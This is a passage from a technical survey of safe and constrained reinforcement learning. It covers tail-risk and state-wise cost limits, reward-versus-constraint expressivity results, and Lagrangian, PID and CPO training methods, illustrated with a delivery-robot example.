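CVaR is ten times higher for the injuries than for the scratches. But it is still an average, so within the worst 1% of trips, less harmful trips can offset more harmful ones. A policy that meets the limit may therefore exceed d on some trips.

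Estimating tail risk takes a lot of data, since in a test of 100 trips the worst 1% is a single trip. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that when events are rare, the estimated costs of some actions are based on little data. Available methods may also be unable to meet a limit on tail risk. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on a navigation task dense with hazards, the return collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit. On simulated running tasks, several methods met the limit and kept their return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differ because controlling tail risk depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

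### Limits at every step

Some safety requirements apply at every moment. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that expected cost averages the danger at one state over the whole trajectory. For example, a car must always keep its distance from other traffic, and it can crash even if its average distance is safe.

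A *state-wise* constraint limits the cost of each step separately:

c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ w for every step t

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only above a stable surface. Careful handling beforehand does not make up for letting go too early. Kushwaha and colleagues list further cases: a limit on the torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding it even once can damage the hardware, and minimum and maximum altitudes for a drone. The limit w can also change with time, as a speed limit does along a road.

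Some papers limit only the *expected* cost of each step, which can still allow a large risk over many steps. If steps are independent, a 0.01% chance of crashing at each step gives about a 9.5% chance of at least one crash in 1,000 steps.

The hard version usually requires knowledge that a learning agent doesn't have at first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) describes one earlier guarantee that assumed a known safe action in every state, and another that assumed a known network of states and actions in which every transition is safe. Zhao and colleagues add that methods which guarantee safety at every step of training tend to be conservative, because the agent can explore only where it is already known to be safe.

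### States that are safe now but cannot stay safe

An agent that meets a limit at the present step may be unable to meet it at the next. Suppose the delivery robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the wall is 1.5 metres away, the robot hasn't touched anything and satisfies every constraint, but no policy can prevent the collision.

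Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define two sets of states to express the difference:

- The *safe set* contains every state that satisfies the constraints now.
- The *feasible set* of a policy π contains every state from which, under π, all later states are safe with probability 1.

The feasible set depends on the policy. At 3 metres from the wall, the robot is in the feasible set of a policy that brakes at 2.5 metres, but not of one that waits until 1 metre. At 1.5 metres, it is in no policy's feasible set. To prevent collisions, a designer therefore has to constrain speed and distance together, well before contact.

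*Feasible* means something different here than in a CMDP. Hao and colleagues call a policy feasible if its feasible set contains at least one state, so a feasible policy could still fail from most starting positions. They also assume that each action has a fully predictable result. If a robot has even a tiny risk of crashing on every trip, no state stays safe forever with probability 1, so a practical definition needs a time horizon and a risk tolerance.

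Expected cost gives little warning of states like the one 1.5 metres from the wall. Hao and colleagues observe that it doesn't directly measure whether an action is moving the system towards a future violation, and that it provides less feedback as violations become rarer. They propose a score between 0 and 1 that rises as a violation gets closer. In its simplest form, with yes-or-no violations and a predictable policy, the score is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. Like the discounted crash penalty, this score shrinks with delay, so with γ = 0.99 a violation 500 steps away scores only about 0.007.

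### Harm that must never occur

The strictest formulation requires the total cost to stay within the limit *almost surely*, which in mathematics means with probability 1:

P(Z ≤ d) = 1

If d = 0, the policy must never cause any harm included in the cost. A higher d allows small harms but still rules out large ones. With d = 1, the robot that scratches one car on some trips passes, but the robot that injures people fails, no matter how rarely it injures them.

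Wachi and colleagues say that almost-sure constraints usually achieve more safety but less reward than constraints on expected values. With d = 0, the delivery robot can comply only by staying parked, which earns no reward, because both routes have some chance of a crash. Making a route safer would not change this unless it eliminated that chance entirely. An almost-sure limit is more useful where a controller can rule out a harm completely, for example by capping the current that reaches a motor.

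A safety guarantee with probability 1 also holds only for the model of the environment. A policy that never crashes in a simulator without dogs may still crash when it encounters a dog.

### How the formulations relate

Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways to state a constraint. They say that one formulation *transforms* into another if, for every limit in the first, some limit in the second accepts exactly the same policies. A *conservative approximation* accepts only policies that meet the original constraint, but may not accept all of them.

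| Original constraint | Relation | Other constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost, or expected visits to unsafe states | transforms into | expected cost at each step, with a limit that changes over time |
| Total cost within a limit almost surely | transforms into | cost of each step within a changing limit almost surely |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | has as a conservative approximation | expected number of steps in unsafe states |

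The two transformations work by keeping track of the unspent budget. Suppose the robot may scratch at most three cars per trip and has already scratched two. Keeping the total within three is then the same as keeping the cost of the next step within one. If η_t is the budget left at step t, it starts at d and follows

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ

where γ is the discount factor for costs, or 1 if there is no discounting.

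Wachi and colleagues consider step-by-step limits promising because they find them easier to handle than limits on a total. In the almost-sure case, however, the changing limit depends on what has happened so far on the trip, so the agent must include the remaining budget in its description of the state. In the expected-cost case, the changing limit is the budget that the policy leaves unspent on average. A designer can't know that number before knowing the policy, so the equivalence is more useful in proofs than in setting limits.

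The conservative approximation relies on Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events occurring is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the robot strays onto a tram line on 1% of its trips and stays there for five steps each time. It meets a 1% limit on the probability of entering the line. But its expected number of steps on the line is 0.05 per trip, five times the approximation's limit of 0.01, so the robot fails the approximate constraint. The two quantities are equal if the cost counts only the first step onto the line.

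CVaR is not among the seven formulations, but it can be related to them. The average of the worst outcomes is at least the average of all outcomes and at most the highest possible cost. For the same d, an almost-sure limit therefore implies a CVaR limit, and a CVaR limit implies an expected-cost limit. A CVaR limit on the worst 1% of trips also implies a chance constraint that keeps the probability of exceeding d at or below 1%. If more than 1% of trips had a cost above d, every trip in the worst 1% would exceed d, so their average would break the CVaR limit.

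Even an expected-cost limit gives some protection against large losses. As long as costs are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ J_c(π) / z

Tetteh and Fleming's example, with a mean cost of 10 and a 10% chance of a cost of 100, is the worst case this rule allows. To use the rule to guarantee that the chance of a cost of 100 is at most one in a million, a designer would need a mean cost below 0.0001. Most policies that meet the one-in-a-million target would fail that test.

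### Risk over repeated use

All these limits apply to one episode, but people use a robot for many. If trips are independent and each has probability p of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in N trips is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as in the cliff grid.

| Number of trips | Short route (1% per trip) | Long route (0.01% per trip) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

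The long route's crash risk, about 1 in 10,000 per trip, seems negligible to the owner of one robot, who might make 100 trips a season and would just meet a 1% limit on the chance of a crash in that time. A fleet of 200 robots that each make 50 trips a day makes 10,000 trips daily, so the same risk gives its operator a 63% chance of at least one crash every day. To keep that daily chance below 1%, the operator needs a risk of about one in a million per trip, a hundredth of the long route's risk, and neither route is that safe.

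Dividing the overall limit by the number of trips (here 1% ÷ 10,000) gives a limit per trip that, by Boole's inequality, is strict enough even if the trips are not independent. The 63% figure does depend on independence. If faulty software updates caused crashes in groups of ten, with the average still at one crash per 10,000 trips, the chance of any crash in 10,000 trips would fall to about 10%. The operator's expected cost would be the same, but a large loss from many crashes at once would be far more likely.

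Lin and colleagues give a formula for risk that depends on the state. Collect the probabilities of moving from one safe state to another in a matrix P₀. Its rows may add up to less than 1, because some of the probability belongs to moves that leave the safe set. The chance of remaining safe for n steps is

μ P₀ⁿ **1**

where μ is the row of starting probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. After many steps, each further step multiplies this chance by roughly the same factor Λ, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If each trip on the long route counts as one step, Λ is 0.9999, and the chance of a clean record halves about every 6,900 trips. Whenever Λ is below 1, an accident is certain sooner or later. A limit on the probability of *ever* having an accident therefore rejects both of the robot's routes, and a designer has to say over what period the limit applies.

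### Danger to others and variability of return

An older line of research measures risk by how widely the agent's own return varies. One approach limits the variance:

maximise E[R] subject to Var(R) ≤ v

where R is the return and v the limit. Wachi and colleagues mention its link to the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's expected profit by the standard deviation of that profit.

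Variance is a poor measure of danger. On the short route, the delivery robot's return is 90 if it arrives and −10 if it crashes, and the variance is 99. A third route goes through a market with unpredictable crowds, where the robot never crashes but takes either 10 or 50 steps with equal probability. The returns are 90 and 50, and the variance is 400. A variance limit of 100 would rule out this harmless route and allow the one with a 1% crash risk. It would also allow a policy that crashes on every trip, because the return would always be −10 and the variance would be zero.

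*Exponential utility*, which Chow and colleagues trace to Howard and Matheson (1972), puts extra weight on bad results. Let L be the total loss, which is the return with its sign reversed. The agent minimises

(1/β) E[exp(βL)]

where β > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. Because the exponential function grows so fast, large losses dominate the average. When β is small, the choice depends on roughly E[L] + (β/2) Var(L), the expected loss plus a charge for variance. When β is very large, only the worst outcome counts.

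Chow and colleagues remark that β is often hard to choose, and a poor choice can make the delivery robot less safe. The robot takes the short route when β is below about 0.039, the safer long route when β is between that and about 0.46, and the short route again when β is higher. A crash leaves it with a return of −10 on the short route and −20 on the long one, which has ten extra steps. An extremely risk-averse robot compares only these two returns, so it accepts a hundred times the crash risk to avoid ten extra steps in the event of a crash.

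Ray and colleagues reject these methods as a definition of safety, arguing that a variance limit, a minimum return or any other risk measure on a single fixed reward mixes the task specification with the safety specification. The results above come from this mixture, since walking time and crashes count toward the same total. If the reward has no term for injuring a pedestrian, an injury doesn't change the return, so no measure of the return's spread will reflect it. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separate costs would transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever job the robot has.

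Their objection concerns the quantity that a risk measure is applied to, since the same mathematics can be applied to return or to a separate measure of safety. The CVaR limit described earlier applies to cost. Lin and colleagues use an exponential criterion to maximise the long-run chance of staying in the safe set, while a separate controller handles performance. The risk-averse algorithms that took the longer route on the cliff grid used return, and they succeeded because the grid's reward included a large penalty for falling. For an investor, the harm is the loss of money, which the return already measures, and the variability of the return is a large part of what the investor wants to limit.

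## Whether a penalty can replace a constraint

A separate cost signal is unnecessary if a single number can cover both performance and harm. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. Szepesvári (2020) gives it two readings in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. It may be advice to researchers to concentrate on problems with one objective, or a claim that one reward function is enough for any problem. On the second reading, the designer needs no separate signal for harm, only a large enough penalty in the reward.

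A penalty can replace a constraint if people want the agent never to cause a particular harm and the agent can avoid it. The penalty can fail if people accept a small probability of harm and want the best performance within that limit.

### Where a large penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that a large enough finite penalty for failure always makes the reward-maximising policy preserve *viability*, the ability to avoid failure altogether. It also shows that raising the penalty further does not make the optimal policy any worse at its task. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, but a designer doesn't need the exact figure because any larger penalty also works. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty under which an optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and gives an algorithm that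 estimates this penalty during training.

Minimising a risk is different from keeping it within a limit. The delivery robot's least risky policy is to stay parked. A penalty above about 910 per crash makes it take the long route, but above about 800,000, even the long route is worth less than staying parked. A high enough penalty therefore stops the robot from delivering, because every policy that delivers parcels carries some risk.

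### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Suppose the robot's reward has no crash penalty and its owner limits the crash probability to 0.1%. A *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, turns this limit into a price per crash. The combined objective is called the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Here J_c is the crash probability and the limit d is 0.001. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ for each crash.

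| Price per crash (λ) | Short route's return after the penalty | Long route's return after the penalty | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.00 | 79.99 | short |
| 500 | 84.00 | 79.94 | short |
| about 910 | 79.90 | 79.90 | tie |
| 1,000 | 79.00 | 79.89 | long |

If the robot has to use the same route on every trip, only the long route meets the limit. But the limit applies to the average crash probability, so the robot can do better by mixing routes, as it did under the 0.5% limit. If it takes the short route on a random share q of trips, its crash probability is 0.01q + 0.0001(1 − q), which reaches the limit of 0.001 when q is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The expected return is then about 80.8, compared with 79.99 for the long route alone, and no other policy within the limit does better.

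The penalty at which the routes tie measures how much reward the owner gives up because of the limit. Loosening the limit from 0.1% to 0.11% would let the robot use the short route slightly more often and gain about 0.091 points per trip, or 910 points for each additional expected crash.

However, a penalty of 910 does not make the robot choose this mixture, because the short route, the long route and every mixture of the two then have the same penalised return. A robot that maximises this return could take the short route 9.1% of the time, never or always. With any lower penalty, it always takes the short route and crashes ten times as often as the limit allows. With a higher penalty, it always takes the long route, or stays parked if the penalty is extreme.

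The owner may not want the mixture anyway. On one trip in eleven, the robot takes a route with a 1% crash risk, and those trips account for about 91% of its crashes. Limiting the crash risk to 0.1% on every trip, given the route taken, would rule out that route. Always taking the long route would then be the best policy, and any penalty between 910 and 800,000 would give it the highest penalized reward.

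A penalty can still fail when the limit applies to every trip. Suppose that limit is a 0.3% crash risk, and a third route takes 18 steps with exactly that risk, giving a return of 81.7 before any penalty. This new route is the best one allowed. It beats the short route only if the crash penalty is above about 1,040, and it beats the long route only if the penalty is below about 590. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the robot never prefers the new route. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a different example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy.

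### Szepesvári's objection

Szepesvári starts with an even smaller problem, which has two states (left and right), two reward signals and a discount factor of zero, so only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns +1 on both signals. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main signal and −1 on the second. The average of the second signal must be at least zero.

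If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the other 20% of starts contribute 0.2 to the second signal, which is enough to offset moving right on a quarter of the left starts. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it can move right on two thirds of those starts. The best policy therefore chooses randomly in the left state, with probabilities that depend on how often the agent starts elsewhere. Neither the randomness nor this dependence is necessary in an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that picks a fixed action in each state and is best from every starting point.

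Szepesvári uses the term *scalarization fallacy* for the idea that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The optimal constrained policy does maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but many other policies may maximise it too. When the constrained optimum has to be random, there is always a deterministic policy that achieves the same Lagrangian value but does not solve the constrained problem.

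He compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, including "always rock". Only the evenly mixed strategy still does well once the opponent can respond. The multiplier is like the opponent. If the delivery robot always took the short route, an owner who could revise the multiplier would raise it, and if the robot always took the long route, the owner would lower it. Only the 9.1% mixture gives the owner no reason to change the multiplier, which is why many training methods keep adjusting it instead of fixing it.

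A problem with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, a result Szepesvári credits to Altman's book. The delivery robot has one constraint and randomises once, when it picks a route. Szepesvári notes that an engineer may still struggle to justify a decision made by chance. But if the designer insists on fixed actions, even checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

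### Which goals a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask more generally whether a task can be expressed by a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. The answer depends on what it means to express a task.

Under the weaker definition, the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal. If that policy takes a fixed action in each state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other always achieves this. Such a reward could select the 18-step route, but the designer would already have to know the route to write it. If the desired policy must be random, no reward can make it the *only* optimum, because whenever it is optimal, so is each fixed-action policy in the mixture.

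The stronger definition requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prefer it because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, they prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them. With one reward and one cost, the ranking must therefore follow a weighted sum of the two.

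1. As in the proof about hackable proxies, any reward function's expected return is a weighted sum of the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state.
2. Suppose a single reward R gives the same ranking as the original problem, which depends only on J_r and J_c. Two policies with equal J_r and equal J_c tie in that ranking, so they must also have equal returns under R.
3. A change in the frequencies that leaves J_r and J_c alone therefore leaves the return under R alone. The possible frequencies fill a solid region, so it is possible to start inside it and go a short way in any direction the region spans. Because the sums are linear, what holds for a short step holds for a long one.
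4. If a linear function never changes while two others stay fixed, it must be a combination of those two. The return under R is therefore w₁J_r + w₂J_c, up to a constant.

A weighted sum of return and crash probability generally cannot reproduce a constrained ranking. In Skalse and Abate's version, policies within the limit are ranked by return, and policies that exceed it rank below them, ordered by how close they come to meeting it. As the delivery robot's share of short trips rises from zero, its rank improves until the share reaches 9.1% and then gets worse. Any weighted sum changes linearly with that share, so it cannot rise and then fall. The exceptions are when every policy meets the limit, when none can, or when reward and safety rank all policies identically.

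Risk aversion causes a related difficulty. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function, such as the exponential utility described earlier, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions identically have returns that differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so no Markov reward can have a return equal to the curved function of another reward's return. Whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a reward based only on the current step cannot reflect.

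The risk theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including ones that are impossible in a given environment. In an environment that branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, a suitable reward can exist. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail to construct that reward, and the reward might not work in other environments.

The same goes for requirements about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to stop before the wall". Skalse and Abate call these *modal*. For the braking robot described earlier, a designer can penalise being less than 2 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so the same reward leaves some states unpenalised even though a collision is unavoidable from them. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task always has an equivalent ordinary reward in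 any one environment but, except in trivial cases, no single reward works in all environments.

Constraints don't solve every problem with specifying objectives either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives and finds that none is best overall. One group of these includes linear temporal logic, which describes the order in which events must happen. Each method in that group can express a task that the others in it cannot.

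### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work from the other direction and ask what a set of preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Their preferences compare probability distributions over *histories*, the sequences of observations and actions an agent goes through. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents such preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

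- *Completeness*: any two options are comparable, even if only as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of a third option C replaces part of each.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
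- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth is new.

A limit on average cost can violate independence. Under the 0.1% limit, the delivery robot's owner prefers "always long" to "always short". Now suppose the long route is fixed for 95% of trips and the owner chooses the route only for the other 5%. Taking the short route on those trips gives an overall crash probability of about 0.06%, which is within the limit, and a higher return, so the owner now prefers the short route, reversing the original preference between the same two options. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the same reversal with four two-step histories.

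One can see this as a defect of rewards or of average limits. Blaming average limits is somewhat persuasive if the harm is an injury to a pedestrian, because the short route is equally dangerous whichever routes the robot takes on its other trips. It is less persuasive if the limit is a shared budget, such as a factory's annual emissions allowance, because whether the factory may emit another tonne depends on what it emits during the rest of the year.

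Violations of the fifth condition are easier to repair, because the state can be extended to record more of the past. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between actions that pay 0 and 1. If it is averse enough to variance, it should choose whichever amount it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. Its policy can do this only if the state includes the first payment.

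A penalty can also enforce a limit on total cost. Suppose the robot may scratch at most three cars per trip. If the state includes the number of cars scratched so far, the reward can penalise only the fourth scratch, and a large enough penalty enforces the limit, provided some policy can guarantee staying within it. *Saute RL* (2022) uses augmented states for limits that must hold with probability one.

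Recording past cost doesn't help the delivery robot find its 9.1% mixture, because the robot incurs no cost until it crashes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier to the state and let it change as the agent acts, which produces the right mixture of behaviour without a fixed penalty.

### Choosing the number before training

Even where a suitable penalty exists, the designer has to find it. Ray and colleagues do not dispute the reward hypothesis, and even treat it as a reason to expect that cost functions can describe a vast range of limits. But they object that a designer cannot convert a safety requirement into the correct penalty and check the result before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

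The owner of the delivery robot can choose a limit of 0.1% without knowing anything about the map. To find the crash penalty at which the two routes tie, 910, the owner needs the length and crash risk of both routes, which the robot is supposed to learn. On the map where the detour is ten steps longer, the same limit still leads to the 9.1% mixture, but the penalty at which the routes tie is about 1,920.

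That difference is also an argument against setting a separate limit for each map. If all crashes do equal harm, the owner gives up 1,920 points to prevent the last crash on one map and only 910 on the other. A fleet that served both maps would gain about 1,010 points, with the same total number of crashes, by allowing one more crash on the first map and one fewer on the second. A single limit for the whole fleet would allow this exchange, as would a single price. Someone who knows how bad a crash is compared with a late parcel has a good reason to set a price, while someone who knows only what risk is acceptable, perhaps because a regulator has set it, has a reason to set a limit.

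Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit marks that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding reductions beyond it. The argument applies better to a motor that runs safely below a rated temperature than to crashes, since cutting the crash probability from 0.1% to 0.01% still prevents nine crashes in every 10,000 trips.

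Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does not account for harm during training, even if the final policy is safe. This is true, but stating a constraint does not prevent that harm either. They say themselves that the CMDP framework alone does not provide a way to stay within the limits while exploring.

Critics of constraints reply that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward, so separating the two only moves the problem from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues answer that people can train cost functions on human data, as they do reward functions, and conjecture that separating "do" from "don't" makes safety requirements easier to learn. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by setting the reward to zero and stating a robot's entire task as constraints. Training then tunes the multipliers, so the designer doesn't have to choose the weights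 by hand but still has to choose the constraints and their thresholds.

### What is impossible and what is only difficult

The expressivity results rule out some uses of a single reward, while the argument from tuning applies even where a suitable reward exists.

| Requirement | Can a single reward select the right policy? | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never fail, where failure is avoidable | Yes, with a large enough penalty | A penalty at or above a minimum that is often impossible to compute |
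| At most a 0.1% crash risk on every trip, with two routes | Yes, with a penalty between 910 and 800,000 | The length and crash risk of both routes |
| At most a 0.3% crash risk on every trip, with the 18-step route added | Not with a crash penalty alone, though another reward exists | The answer itself |
| At most a 0.1% crash risk on average | No, a penalty of 910 only produces a tie | A limit, or a multiplier that keeps changing |
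| At most three scratches per trip, where a policy can guarantee it | Yes, if the state includes the number so far | That number and a large enough penalty |
| Always able to stop before the wall | Yes, in one known environment | The braking distance on every surface |

In this example, the average limit is the only one that no fixed Markov reward can replace, because its best policy is random. If the owner rejects that randomness, and with it the occasional dangerous trip, the proof that rewards are inadequate no longer applies. The remaining reason to use a separate limit is practical. The owner can state an acceptable risk before training, but the penalty that achieves it depends on routes and risks the robot has not yet discovered.

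## Training a policy to stay within a risk limit

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty while the policy learns, so the right value doesn't have to be known in advance. Constrained Policy Optimization calculates a new penalty at every update, and Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes.

### The Lagrangian loop

Lagrangian training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
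2. Estimate its average return J_r and average cost J_c from the batch.
3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises J_r − λJ_c.
4. Raise λ if J_c is above the limit d, and lower it if J_c is below.

The fourth step uses the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

where η is a step size. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm.

For the third step, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) trains one neural network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost. The predictions give each action two *advantages*, which measure how much more reward and how much more cost the action leads to than the policy's average action in the same state. An action becomes more likely if its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage.

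Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of d = 0.001, λ starts at 0 and η is 50,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each batch measures the crash probability exactly and that the robot always settles on the best route for the current λ.

- **First update.** With λ = 0, the robot takes the short route and crashes on 1% of trips. The excess is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, so λ rises by 50,000 × 0.009, to 450.
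- **Second update.** The routes tie at a price of about 910, so the robot still takes the short route. The excess is again 0.009, and λ rises to 900.

A third update brings λ to 1,350, and the robot switches to the long route. Its crash probability is now 0.0009 below the limit, so each further update lowers λ by only 45. After ten of these updates, λ is back at 900, the robot returns to the short route for one round, and the cycle repeats.

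Over the whole cycle, the robot meets the limit exactly. It takes the short route in one round out of eleven (9.1%), the same share as in the best mixture of routes. But no single policy in the cycle mixes the routes this way. An owner who stops training at a random round has a one in eleven chance of getting a robot that crashes ten times as often as the limit allows. This is why some guarantees for Lagrangian training apply to the average of all the policies rather than to the last one.

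Real policies change more gradually, but the crash rate measured from a real batch is noisier. In a batch of 100 trips, it is either zero or at least 1%. Whichever route the robot took, a batch without a crash lowers λ by 50 and a batch with one crash raises it by 450.

### Delay, oscillation and PID control

λ is a running total of past errors, so it responds late. It is still low when the cost first exceeds the limit, and still high after the cost has come back down. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, call the Lagrangian method "a post-violation remedial approach" that may oscillate and overshoot.

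In a simple model of this, a navigation robot has a cost limit of 25. Its cost rises by 10 per round of training when λ = 0, stays the same when λ = 1 and falls by 10 when λ = 2. It starts with a cost of 45 and λ = 1, and η is 0.02. The table compares the ordinary rule with one that adds 0.05 times the current excess cost to λ.

| Round | Cost, ordinary rule | λ, ordinary rule | Cost, with the added term | Price, with the added term |
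|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 1.0 | 45 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 41 | 1.8 | 26 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 22 | 2.3 | 16 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.9 | 17 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 23 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 27 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 27 | 0 | 28 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 47 | 0.3 | 26 | 1.1 |

Under the ordinary rule, the cost drops below the limit in round 4, but by then λ is more than twice the level that holds the cost steady. The cost therefore keeps falling to zero, and the robot gives up reward to be safer than the limit requires. When the cost rises above the limit of 25 again in round 12, λ is zero, and the next violation is larger than the first. The added term takes effect immediately and shrinks with the excess, so the swings die down.

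That term is the "P" in *PID control*, a standard engineering method found in thermostats and cruise control. A PID controller sets the price from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, and the three K's are gains that the designer chooses. The ordinary rule uses only the integral term. The derivative term acts earliest. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20, this term raises the penalty even though the robot is still within the limit of 25.

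In 2020, Stooke and colleagues used PID control to adjust λ. According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), this reduces oscillation around the limit and reaches a policy within it sooner. However, the designer must tune three gains instead of one step size, and the derivative term also reacts to random jumps in the measured cost. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) still describes Lagrangian methods, including the PID version, as very sensitive to their settings.

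Belouadah and colleagues use a correction that adapts to how quickly the cost responds to changes in the policy. While the cost exceeds the limit, their method charges

λ + α × excess ÷ (slope of the cost)²

where α is between 0 and 1 and the slope says how fast the cost changes as the network's parameters change. With an excess of 10 and a slope of 5, the nearest policy on the limit is roughly 2 units away. With a slope of 0.5 it is 20 units away, and the policy needs a much stronger push. The correction disappears once the policy is within the limit, so the constrained problem keeps the same candidate solutions. On navigation and locomotion tasks, Belouadah and colleagues report a faster return to safety than earlier methods and higher returns within the limit. Their proof of convergence assumes smooth functions and suitable step sizes, and it covers where training ends up, not the violations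 on the way.

Hazra and colleagues push the policy to reduce its cost even before it reaches the limit. Let x be the estimated excess, which is negative when the policy is within the limit, and let κ be a fixed penalty factor. The penalty is κx above the limit and κα(e^(x/α) − 1) below it, where α is now a positive constant that sets how quickly the curve levels off. A policy within the limit therefore gets a small bonus for reducing its cost further, but the bonus never exceeds κα, so extreme caution gains it little. However, the bonus also changes which policy is best. By a rough calculation, if κ is twice the ideal multiplier, training settles about 0.69α below the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* makes the general point that explicit penalties of this kind introduce a bias and lead to policies that are not the best for the original problem. Still, an owner may be happy to give up some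 reward for a safety margin if the measured cost is unreliable.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, a method that keeps no running total and so cannot accumulate an outdated penalty weight. It extends *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), which improves a policy in small steps. Data from the current policy are of little use for predicting how a very different policy would perform, so TRPO searches only a *trust region*, a set of policies that behave similarly to the current one. CPO searches the part of that region that also appears to meet the cost limit.

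Calculating the true cost of every nearby policy would take far too long, so CPO uses straight-line estimates. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, g the direction in which the return rises fastest, b the same for cost, and e = J_c − d the current excess. Each update solves

maximise g·Δ subject to e + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The matrix H converts a change in parameters into a change in behaviour, and δ sets the size of the trust region.

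If the best step for reward also meets the estimated limit, CPO takes it. If that step would break the limit, CPO takes the best step that doesn't. If no step in the trust region meets the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and takes the step that reduces cost the most, called the *recovery step*.

Suppose the excess is 10, the cost changes by 50 per unit of Δ, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.141 (δ = 0.01, with H as the identity matrix). The policy needs to move 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 units to reach the limit, further than the trust region allows. The recovery step moves it 0.141 units and cuts the excess by about 7.1, to 2.9. In the next update, the limit is about 0.06 units away, so CPO can reach the limit and use the rest of the step to improve the reward.

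When a feasible step exists, the theory behind CPO bounds the cost of the new policy:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

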